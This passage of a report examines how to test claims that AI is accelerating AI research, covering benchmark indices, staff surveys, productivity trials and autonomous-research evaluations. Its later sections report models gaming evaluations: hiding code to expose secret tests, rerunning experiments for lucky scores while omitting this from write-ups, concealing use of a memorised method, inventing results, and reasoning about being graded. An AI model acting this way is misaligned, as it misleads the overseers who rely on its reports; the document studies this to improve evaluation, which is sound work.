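Saturation makes an index less reliable, as it does a single benchmark. On a benchmark with a discrimination of 1, a rise from 50% to 55% means an ability increase of 0.2 units, but a rise from 94% to 99% means an increase of 1.8. Near the top, a few wrong entries in the answer key can therefore affect estimated ability more than a real difference between two models does. They can also cap scores, so that a strong model looks only slightly better than its predecessor and a real acceleration goes undetected. Epoch AI expects benchmarks with high discrimination to saturate quickly, so they give the least warning. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index were below the level of Mythos Preview, which made the model's score and all three ratios more uncertain.

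Training aimed at the benchmarks can have the opposite effect and exaggerate an acceleration. The three measures on which Epoch found an acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. This makes it easy to train models by trial and reward, and companies have prioritised these fields. WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. The concern is greater for a company's own index because the company both trains the models and picks the tests. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may optimise more for its internal benchmarks than for public ones. An assessor could recalculate the index without the benchmarks that most resemble the training tasks and check whether it still shows an acceleration.

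Comparing the current rate of progress with a slow earlier period can show a doubling even if the rate hasn't changed recently. The later rate found by Ho and colleagues, 0.689 units a year, is nearly double the rate before April 2024 but only 1.25 times the average of 0.55 over their whole period. A company that kept this pace through 2026 could report a factor of about 2, 1.25 or 1, depending on the years it chose for comparison. METR's estimate of about 2 for Anthropic uses a baseline that starts in March 2024, so the baseline already includes most of that earlier speed-up.

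An assessor can also mistake a single jump for a lasting change. Some of Mythos Preview's score may come from an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic could not repeat every few months. Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the new trend would continue. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the older trend, but this doesn't settle the question because Mythos Preview reportedly belongs to a larger class of model than the Opus series. To tell a jump from a faster trend, an assessor needs scores from several later models of comparable size, and should test whether two parallel lines, one higher than the other, fit the scores as well as a steeper line does.

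Outsiders may not have those later models. Public data leave out models that a company uses only internally, and usually date the others by their release. An outside index can therefore stay flat for months while the company's internal models improve, then jump when one is released. The jump looks like an acceleration even if progress inside the company was steady.

### Checking a company that reports no speed-up

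In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reported that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, was above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

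On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind its growing capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) connects the remark to the release of four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

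The two statements could both be true. Kavukcuoglu spoke after three more models had come out, and AI could be doing much of the work without speeding up overall progress. Four releases in five weeks do not by themselves show faster progress, particularly when the models differ mainly in how they trade speed against depth. Only models that beat the company's previous best would move the frontier of its index.

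Public scores can't settle whether AI progress has sped up. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives Argon 53 on Artificial Analysis' own index, against 30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's last model above its smaller Flash class. The two models are more than seven months apart. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 41, but because it is a smaller model, its score is little evidence of how capable Google's best internal model was. Argon's date is also uncertain by about two weeks. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced it on 30 September as "rolling out soon", while Faisal dates its release to 13 October, and its internal deployment must have come before then.

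To check the October claim, an outsider would need the internal series, including unreleased models, and the period over which Google DeepMind calls it steady. If the series starts in mid-2024, "steady" could mean steady at the faster pace that came with reasoning models. The outsider would also need to know what ratio counts as "significant", since the company's threshold gives no number, and how the test treated Argon. Extra compute may well explain an above-trend score, but the score is still above trend. The fair procedure is to report the slope with and without Argon and address the explanation separately.

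An assessor can check whether the test would detect a real doubling in the pace of progress by simulating one in the company's own data. The assessor raises the scores after a chosen date as if the pace had doubled then, adds realistic noise, and reruns the test many times. If the test misses the simulated doubling in half the runs, finding no doubling in the real data is weak evidence that none occurred. Simulations by Ho and colleagues suggest that noise affects detection time most, since an eightfold increase in noise made detection take about four times as long. A single company also has fewer models than the whole field, so a test on its data will probably take longer to detect a doubling.

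### The minimum data file

Anyone who wants to redo the test needs the following, which would fit in a few spreadsheets and a short script.

| Part of the file | Contents |
|---|---|
| Models | A code name for each model, released or not; its internal deployment date; its announcement and release dates, if any; its size class |
| Scores | Every result for every model and benchmark, with the number of questions, the tools and attempts allowed, and the date of the test |
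| Benchmarks | A code name and version for each; the score that guessing would earn; the highest score possible; whether the company trained models on similar tasks |
| Links to public data | Results for several public models on the internal benchmarks, and for several internal models on public ones |
| Analysis | The code; the rule for which models count; the baseline period; every break that staff tried, with the ratio and its range; the result of the planted-doubling check |

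The calculation uses only scores and dates, so a company could keep its benchmarks' names and questions secret. The scores would still reveal how good its unreleased models are, information it may want to share only with an outside assessor. Companies can easily neglect the links between their data and public data. Anthropic's index shared few models and benchmarks with Epoch's, so nobody could compare the two sets of scores directly.

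## Finding out how much of the speed-up AI caused

While a company's AI tools were improving, it probably also hired researchers, bought chips and raised money, so even a complete data file would not show why its progress had sped up. To find AI's share, an assessor has to estimate how fast the company would have progressed with the same staff, compute and spending but no AI assistance.

Suppose a company's pace of progress has doubled, and faster growth in compute alone would have raised it by a factor of 1.25. That leaves a factor of 2 ÷ 1.25 = 1.6 for AI and everything else combined, such as unusually good hires or a lucky discovery. The company can therefore be below a twofold threshold even if AI caused a large share of the speed-up. METR tentatively put AI's share of Anthropic's current speed-up at about 80%, which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts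 into progress 1.7 times as fast because of AI.

Four kinds of evidence bear on the question: staff surveys, randomised trials, work records, and interviews about specific advances.

### What staff believe

Surveys take little effort, and they may be the only quick source of evidence about models that only the company's staff can use, but they are easy to get wrong. Because Claude Opus 4.6 had already passed most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, the company's February 2026 risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that the model could not automate research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, describes the survey's flaws.

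The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. The framing may also have pushed people towards low answers, because the survey's title named the safety level at stake and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

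Five of the 16 participants at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic sent follow-up messages only to those five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR called it a significant issue that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a negative one. METR left the issue out of the findings in its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a field of research.

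For its next model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that it suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with respondents. It did not do so this time, which was better than questioning only the people who gave inconvenient answers.

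Both surveys asked about replacing researchers, not about uplift. The poll in which staff reported a fourfold uplift was informal, voluntary and run on Slack. According to Forecasting AI Futures, respondents chose from fixed options, and the question included an example of a 1.25-fold uplift that may have influenced their answers.

People can also mean different things by "four times as productive". Redwood Research distinguishes several meanings:

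- AI is as useful as having every employee work four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking.
- AI is as useful as having four times as many employees, which is worth much less.
- The work that staff did last week would have taken four times as long without AI.

An engineer could truthfully report the last of these after spending a week on charts that nobody would have bothered to make by hand. Redwood guessed in April that AI helped Anthropic about as much as having everyone work 1.55 times faster would.

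A larger survey shows how much the wording matters. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers how they use AI at work. METR (2026) reported in May that the median respondent estimated a threefold change in speed, but the median estimate for the change in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. When the same question was asked about different dates, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The rising trend may be more trustworthy than the levels, since people who exaggerate probably do so for every year. But respondents estimated the March 2025 figure from memory, and a trial from that spring gives reason to doubt it.

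### What trials measure

In that trial, experienced open-source programmers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR decided at random, task by task, whether they could use AI. Random assignment spreads the hard tasks evenly between the two groups on average, so a difference in completion time should come from AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer), according to METR (2026). The programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

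The slowdown finding is out of date, since the tools dated from February to June 2025. The gap between the programmers' estimates and the measured effect still matters, because company surveys rely on the same kind of judgement. The gap may be smaller at an AI company, since some of the programmers' error came from inexperience with the tools.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Among the ten developers who had taken part before, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, but METR believes the true speed-ups were larger and calls its data very weak evidence of their size.

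Developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the study, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to the group without AI. The study was therefore missing the developers and tasks that AI would have sped up most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. The timings became doubtful too, because developers worked on other things while an AI agent was running. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes this trial method as "now unreliable".

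*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyses the data and gives some idea of the bias. It estimates a speed-up of 6% overall but 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This fits METR's explanation, since developers were holding back tasks of that kind. The reanalysis can't measure the gains on tasks that nobody submitted.

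### What code counts imply

Work records don't depend on what people believe about AI's effect, but they measure activity rather than progress. The share of code that AI writes is the weakest of these measures, because AI can fill a codebase with code that nobody needed. Counting experiments can also overstate progress. In one session that Anthropic describes, Mythos Preview finished optimising a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran identical code to try to get a lucky measurement.

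The amount of code per person is more informative. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate researcher uplift from Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code. The estimate is a personal opinion that some of Kwa's colleagues dispute.

The simplest approach treats the rest of the job as a strict bottleneck, so that every finding needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. If coding takes a share b of the working day and AI makes it s times faster, then

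uplift = 1 ÷ ((1 − b) + b ÷ s)

If a researcher spends half the day coding and now codes eight times faster, the uplift is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.0625) = 1.78. Even infinitely fast coding would not raise it above 2. This calculation assumes that more code is useless without more of the other work, so the researcher would also produce only 1.78 times as much code. An eightfold increase in code is therefore impossible if that assumption holds and people write only code that helps.

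Kwa therefore prefers a standard formula from economics, which lets extra code make up for some of the missing other work:

uplift = (increase in code)^b

With b at 0.5, an eightfold increase in code gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8, even if AI doesn't help with the other half of the job. The result barely changes when Kwa varies how easily code can replace other work, but it changes considerably with code quality.

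| Assumption about the eightfold increase | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|
| Code is a poor replacement for other work | 2.75 |
| Basic formula | 2.83 |
| Code is a good replacement for other work | 3.07 |
| AI speeds up routine code much more than important code | 2.33 to 2.66 |
| The same, and AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same function | 1.84 to 2.08 |

The 1.83 figure is shaky, as Kwa admits, because it comes from ten developers in the 2025 trial. Some evidence suggests that longer code explains little of the recent growth. In late 2025, AI wrote most of Anthropic's code, and output per person was already 2.5 times the 2021–2024 average. Output per person then more than tripled over the next two quarters. Kwa settles on an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone.

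This looks somewhat too confident. The formula assumes that people divide their time sensibly, so that extra code is worth the time it takes. Staff may write more code because coding has become fun, or because the company publishes graphs of how much they write. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and half of what remains after trimming is worthless, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 2.7-fold and the uplift to 1.6. Anthropic could narrow the range by measuring how its researchers now divide their day and by having reviewers judge a random sample of code from before and after. It would also have to separate research code from product code, since a better app does not speed up research.

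### From uplift to the pace of progress

An uplift of 2.5 makes progress less than 2.5 times as fast, because progress also depends on compute for experiments and training runs. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, making engineers 1.6 times as fast makes overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

Redwood Research uses two formulas for the conversion, in which 1 stands for the situation without AI:

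algorithmic pace = labour^w × experiment compute^(1 − w)

overall pace = ⅔ × algorithmic pace + ⅓

The weight w is the importance of labour relative to compute for experiments, and Redwood's best guess is 0.55. Labour means effective labour, so a fourfold uplift multiplies it by 4. If experiment compute is unchanged, the algorithmic pace is multiplied by 4^0.55, or about 2.15, and the overall pace by about 1.75.

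Cotra works in the opposite direction, starting with a doubling of overall progress and estimating the labour needed to achieve it. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because both the size of Anthropic's speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so w is 0.5 and the algorithmic pace rises only with the square root of labour. Researchers would therefore need between 2² = 4 and 3² = 9 times as much effective labour.

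The answer is very sensitive to that assumption. Redwood considers weights of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible as well.

| Weight of labour (w) | Labour needed for 2x algorithmic pace | For 2.5x | For 3x | Overall pace from a fourfold uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7x | 3.7x | 4.8x | 2.1 |
| 0.55 | 3.5x | 5.3x | 7.4x | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 4x | 6.3x | 9x | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 10x | 21x | 39x | 1.3 |

The same survey result can therefore put a company past a twofold threshold or far short of it. In April, Anthropic estimated that staff productivity would have to rise about 40-fold to double overall progress, ten times the fourfold uplift it had observed. In this model, an uplift of 40 is necessary only if w is 0.3 or slightly lower. Redwood was very sceptical of Anthropic's estimate and asked the company to publish the model behind it or have a third party review that model.

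Nobody has measured w well. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most of the AI researchers interviewed said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run, and one described a backlog of experiments already waiting for compute. These impressions favour a lower weight for labour but don't provide a numerical estimate.

Cotra adds that the required uplift grows over time because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of doubled progress, keeping up that pace may take about a tenfold uplift. Cotra means that each researcher would do ten days of work in one, which is worth more than a team of ten. Anthropic staff have informally reported an uplift of roughly twelvefold, which fits this figure, but self-reports are poor confirmation of anything this precise.

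The model also shows how extra compute can be mistaken for AI's contribution. If w is 0.55 and experiment compute stays fixed, researchers need 5.3 times as much effective labour to raise the algorithmic pace 2.5-fold. If experiment compute also grows 2.5-fold, they need only 2.5 times as much labour. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers speed up has a strong incentive to buy them more compute, and that accounting for this extra compute cuts AI's share of Anthropic's speed-up to less than half. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, but training compute is separate from experiment compute.

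Tadepalli's argument rests on an incentive, so it needs checking against what Anthropic actually spent on experiments. If AI's help was the reason for buying the chips, one could also credit AI with their effect. Since Anthropic's threshold includes a test of causation, the company should say whether it counts that effect as AI's.

### Tracing particular advances

Interviews start from specific advances, so they need no conversion from labour to progress. An interviewer picks an improvement that made a model better and asks the people who made it what AI contributed. Anthropic used this method when Mythos Preview rose above the earlier trend. Anthropic stated in the system card that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research", because the people involved had confirmed that they made them without significant help from the AI models available at the time. Anthropic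 called this its most direct evidence but also "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were sensitive. It gave external reviewers more detail.

The claim may well be true. Earlier models were less capable, and Todd points out that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, so a larger training run may explain part of the jump. But a reader of the system card could not check any of this, and "significant" help is hard to define. If a researcher had the crucial idea unaided, then tested it in a week instead of a month because Claude wrote the code, the researcher would rightly claim the idea, but the three weeks saved would still be part of the speed-up. Interviews also cover only the gains the company can identify, and many small improvements may add up to as much as one well-known one.

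Anthropic found that staff accounts of AI's successes were unreliable too. In the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. When the company followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic concedes that checking only the positive claims introduced some bias. A fairer check would pick advances at random from a complete list, including those that staff credit to people, and compare the staff account of each with dated code changes and chat transcripts.

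Anthropic also argued that the jump could only reflect help from earlier models, so it did not count against Mythos Preview. Redwood Research replied that such help would count against it, because if weaker models had already caused a large speed-up, a stronger model should cause a larger one.

### A stronger test

The most convincing evidence would come from a company that randomly limited AI access for some of its own projects. For future studies, METR suggests shorter and more intensive experiments, higher pay, fixed tasks, and randomising by person instead of by task. A company also has the advantage of being able to assign staff to projects instead of relying on volunteers.

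The company might take 24 research projects that are about to start and pair them by size, subject and compute budget. A coin toss decides which project in each pair may use the newest models, while the other is limited to the tools that staff had in 2024. The company records each project's goal in advance and gives both projects in a pair the same compute. Reviewers who don't know which projects used the newest models decide when each goal has been met. The company could also double the experiment compute for a randomly chosen half of the pairs. Comparing those pairs with the rest would give an estimate of w, the number that the conversion to overall progress depends on.

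The result would still be rough. If paired projects typically differ in length by a factor of two for reasons unrelated to AI, then with 12 pairs a measured uplift of 3 would have a range of about 2 to 4.5. At a weight of 0.55, that corresponds to an overall pace of 1.3 to 1.9 times the pace without AI, which narrowly rules out a doubling. At a weight of 0.7, the same measurement would not rule out a doubling.

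If the true uplift is 3, each restricted project loses two thirds of its output for as long as the limit lasts. A company that restricts 12 of its 200 similar projects would therefore lose about 4% of its research output. That loss is tolerable, but managers would be tempted to exempt the most urgent projects, which matter most for the pace of progress. Staff who are out of practice at working without AI would also bias the uplift estimate upward, while restricted teams that use code and findings from their AI-assisted colleagues would bias it downward.

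A less disruptive version would give the restricted teams last year's model instead of limiting them to what was available in 2024. Fewer people would object, but the comparison would leave out whatever speed-up last year's model already provided. METR's pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 had the same limitation.

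## Testing whether models can do AI research on their own

A company can measure how much AI speeds up its researchers and still not know whether AI could replace them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both have thresholds for AI that could replace researchers at close to the cost of human staff. The most direct way to check whether a model has reached such a threshold is to give it a research problem and see how far it gets without help.

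### How such a test works

The assessor picks an open research task, one whose solution the model can't look up, and limits the computing power, money and time the model can use. The model works as an agent, with tools for running code, reading files and perhaps searching the web. The assessor then scores the result using a set rule. Ideally, human researchers attempt the same task under the same limits, because the model's score means little without knowing how well people would do.

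The most important choice in designing these tests is how to score them. A computer can score thousands of attempts quickly, but only on problems where a number can measure success. Experts can judge almost any kind of research, but each judgement may take them days, so a test that relies on them will cover few problems.

Earlier benchmarks focused on engineering. RE-Bench gave agents and human experts seven research-engineering problems under time limits, and PaperBench tested whether agents could replicate published papers from scratch. Agents have since improved greatly at technical work. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) reports that METR's time horizon for leading models rose from about 40 minutes in 2024 to about six hours in 2025, and has risen further in 2026.

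Three studies come closer to research itself. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers and had those papers' authors grade the results.

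| | TasteVal | InnovationEval | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Eight problems, such as selecting training data for a language model | Invent a training method that beats a strong existing one | Answer a paper's central question and write it up for a leading conference |
| Budget per attempt | 40 hours of use of one H100 chip, within 120 hours | 3,000 chip-hours | Six days, $3,000 for running the model, and credit for renting chips |
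| Tools | A separate coding agent; the web | A sandbox without internet access | A virtual machine, rented chips, the web and AI reviewers |
| Score | Automatic, on data hidden from the tested model | Share of the human method's gain | A grade from 1 to 6, as at a conference |
| Human comparison | The best of at least two experts on each task, from 24 in all | The published method | The authors' own paper |

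### What the three studies found

Jaffe and Sherburn wanted to separate judgement about experiments from skill at coding. The tested model describes an experiment in words, a fixed coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 carries it out, and the tested model reads the result and decides what to try next. The experts worked through the same coding agent. The main measure is

compute multiplier = compute the expert needs for a given score ÷ compute the model needs for that score

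If an expert takes 40 hours to reach a score and a model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

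The quality of the models' final results improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no significant sign of speeding up. The two trends are compatible because a model can get a multiplier of 2 by matching the expert's final result in half the time, even if it then makes no further improvement. An assessor who saw only the first trend would overestimate how quickly the models' research was improving.

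The models in InnovationEval did far worse. Epoch AI compared them with SDPO, a published technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. Adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains outside the task's scope reduced the figure to 15%, and even this seems to have come from existing methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Fable 5 still could not match SDPO's original result when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper, so coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle.

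Kirgis and colleagues ran their two main tests with Claude Opus 4.8. In one, agents studied the personas that language models adopt. In the other, they looked for a way to detect when tabular data has shifted away from a model's assumptions. The agents did all the engineering, including fixing broken chip servers and running hundreds of experiments, but Kirgis and colleagues gave the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

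The agents started well, with hypotheses much like the authors' own early ideas. They then discarded most of these after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agents' AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent started again with a different approach, although both had time and money left.

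Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced much the same failures, which makes it less likely that a badly built agent caused them.

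### Why the results point in different directions

The choice of model does not fully explain the difference in results, because Opus 4.8 failed both of Kirgis and colleagues' tests but had a multiplier of 0.84 in TasteVal, which is statistically indistinguishable from the experts' level. The same model can therefore be close to an expert at choosing experiments and still produce papers that experts reject outright.

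A more likely explanation is that models get feedback during TasteVal. After each experiment, the model sees a score on data similar to the final test, so it can keep only what works. For four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also made versions that hid the scoring method and the scores. On these, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts never tried the harder versions and might have done worse on them too, so the models' performance relative to people may have fallen less.

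Other work fits this explanation. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents developed training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks can measure, and their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. By contrast, the models in *rTaste* (2026) had no score to improve and had to propose small experiments inspired by a recent paper. Most proposals were sound, but few opened a new direction.

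The studies also compare models with different kinds of human work. TasteVal gave its experts the same 40 chip-hours as the models. InnovationEval compared models with SDPO, a method that worked well enough to be worth copying. Many human teams with 3,000 chip-hours would probably fail to match SDPO too, but InnovationEval didn't test any. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents six days for a question on which the authors had spent months. InnovationEval and the Kirgis study show that the models fell short of good published or conference-level research, but they don't show how a typical researcher would have done under the same limits.

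Novelty is a weaker explanation than it first appears. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component new to the literature, but the experts didn't invent anything either. Of the experts' submissions, 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% modified a known component. A 40-hour test on one chip may not require invention, in which case it can't show whether a model is capable of it.

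### What spoils a test, and how it shows in the logs

Contamination means that the task or its solution was in the model's training data. Two models released while Epoch AI was finishing its study, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, but did not mention this in its write-up. The evidence was in the logs, which showed that Astra had searched the starting code for "SDPO". An assessor should look for names that the task never mentioned, and for a complete method that appears without prior exploration. Unpublished questions prevent contamination only until their answers are published. The personas paper is now public, so future models may be trained on its answer.

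Write-ups can also overstate results. In InnovationEval, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 both reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, reporting the best of 20 runs of an unchanged method will produce a false gain of about 1.9 points on average. Signs of such reruns are many runs in the logs with the same settings and a report of only the best one. Rerunning the final method several times from new random starting points would expose the false gain.

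*Into the Unknown* (2026) points out that a paper can read as sound even if nobody ran its experiments as described. The problem seems to be common. Researchers found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-written papers in that benchmark, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026). Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misrepresentation in their final papers, but the logs recorded five cases in which a helper agent invented or misreported results. The main agent, which was told to check the helpers' work, caught all five.

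Some models exploit the scoring rule. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model hid code in intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted such attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. A company could truthfully report any of them, so outsiders need to know how many attempts involved cheating and how the company scored them.

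Such cheating usually appears in the logs as access to off-limits files or as a submission containing code unrelated to the problem, but someone has to find it among days of activity. Jaffe and Sherburn used an auditor built on Opus 5.5, and people confirmed whatever it flagged. The auditor flagged none of the official submissions from the current leading models, including Opus 5.5 itself. That is encouraging, but a human review of a random sample of unflagged submissions would provide stronger evidence, since an auditor may overlook tricks that the same model would use.

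A capable model can look incapable if its compute budget is too small. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, attempts to speed up the training of a small language model ran for up to eight days on eight chips. Prime Intellect contrasts this with OpenAI's own test on a similar task, which used one chip for less than a day, and an internal Anthropic test that ran on ordinary processors. If a model is still improving when its budget runs out, the result is only a lower bound on what it can do. In TasteVal, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs improved in the last 10 of their 40 chip-hours, compared with 21% of GPT-5's, so a shorter test would have hidden some of the difference between the two models.

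Extra budget doesn't help a model that fails to use it. Kirgis and colleagues' agents with Opus 4.8 finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, while GPT-5.6 Sol spent its full $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours of its time unused. An assessor could use the spending record to tell which problem occurred. They could then prompt an agent that stops early to continue, or release the money in daily portions to one that spends too fast, and see whether the result improves.

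The hardest problem to rule out is that a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how it will be graded or rewarded. An assessor can search the logs for such reasoning, and for sudden mistakes on steps that the model handles well elsewhere. But a model may adjust its behaviour without writing down why, so the absence of these signs doesn't prove that it performed as well as it could. As a partial check, the assessor can compare the model's test results with what it does in the company's ordinary work.

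Developers can also deliberately limit a model's abilities. Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic did this to Fable 5 for frontier AI research, and both Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of TasteVal's eight tasks. Refusals are easy to find in the logs, but answers weakened without notice are harder to detect. To check a threshold claim, the assessor has to test the version that the company's own researchers use, since a public version might fail tasks that the internal one would pass.

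### What a pass or a fail would imply

A threshold for replacing every researcher requires a model to handle every essential part of the job. One clear failure is therefore strong evidence that the model hasn't reached the threshold, provided it had enough resources, the developer had not restricted it, and the test covered work the staff actually do. The rejected papers are reasonable evidence that Opus 4.8 could not have replaced a research staff. We can infer little from them about stronger models that have been released since or remain internal. They also don't rule out a large acceleration of research, which doesn't require full replacement.

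A pass proves less, because no test suite covers the whole job. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* lists over sixty tasks in the research workflow of a frontier AI company. TasteVal covers designing and interpreting experiments, but not choosing which problems are worth solving. Models are still worse than people at that kind of choice. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human expert and 50% for guessing.

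The cost condition is also harder to meet than it looks from the price of an attempt alone. An attempt by Opus 5.5 costs $282, about 32 times less than an expert's at $9,123. But suppose that on less tidy work only one attempt in ten gives a usable result, and that checking each attempt costs $500. A usable result would then cost 10 × ($282 + $500) = $7,820, which removes most of the saving. At $5,000 per check, it would cost $52,820. That is almost six times the cost of an expert's attempt, so it would exceed Anthropic's limit of five times even if every expert attempt succeeded. And if a human researcher does the checking, the model hasn't replaced the whole staff, regardless of cost.

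Even a suite that covered all sixty tasks would test them one at a time. In a research organisation, teams compete for the same chips, one project's mistake can mislead another, and a decision to start a large training run may rest on months of small results. A model that gets each of 20 successive decisions right 95% of the time gets all 20 right only 36% of the time, unless something catches its errors. Colleagues with different backgrounds may notice a human researcher's mistakes, but copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots.

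A closer test would give a model a whole team's responsibilities and share of the chips for several months, and let it choose its projects. A similar human team would work with the same budget, and reviewers would judge both teams' results without knowing which team produced them. People could still stop anything dangerous, but the company would have to record every time they stepped in to rescue the research. If the model's team did about as well as the human team at a comparable cost, it might meet Google DeepMind's automation threshold, if that threshold is read as requiring the automation of only one team, but not Anthropic's.

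## Fixing the test in advance and registering the result

A company that tests its own models usually sees the data before it has decided how to analyse them. It can then choose the baseline, the models and the type of curve knowing what result each choice gives. In the invented trend-break example, moving the break, adding a model or changing a model's date shifted the ratio from 1.7 to values between 1.3 and 2.1. Such choices can also change results from real data. According to Lorica, METR's estimate of about 2 for Anthropic fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

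The number of possible analyses grows quickly because the choices multiply. Three baselines, two sets of models and two types of curve make 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 analyses. Suppose the true ratio is 1.7 and the twelve results scatter around it independently, with a standard deviation of 0.25. On average, the highest will be about 2.1 and the lowest about 1.3, so a company that reports only one result could report a ratio above or below a threshold of 2. In practice, the twelve results would scatter less because the analyses would share most of their data, but there are also far more than twelve reasonable analyses.

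An analyst can bias a result without acting in bad faith. An analyst who expects a ratio below 2 and gets 2.1 will look for a mistake, and may find a defensible reason to drop a model. The same analyst would probably have accepted 1.7 without checking.

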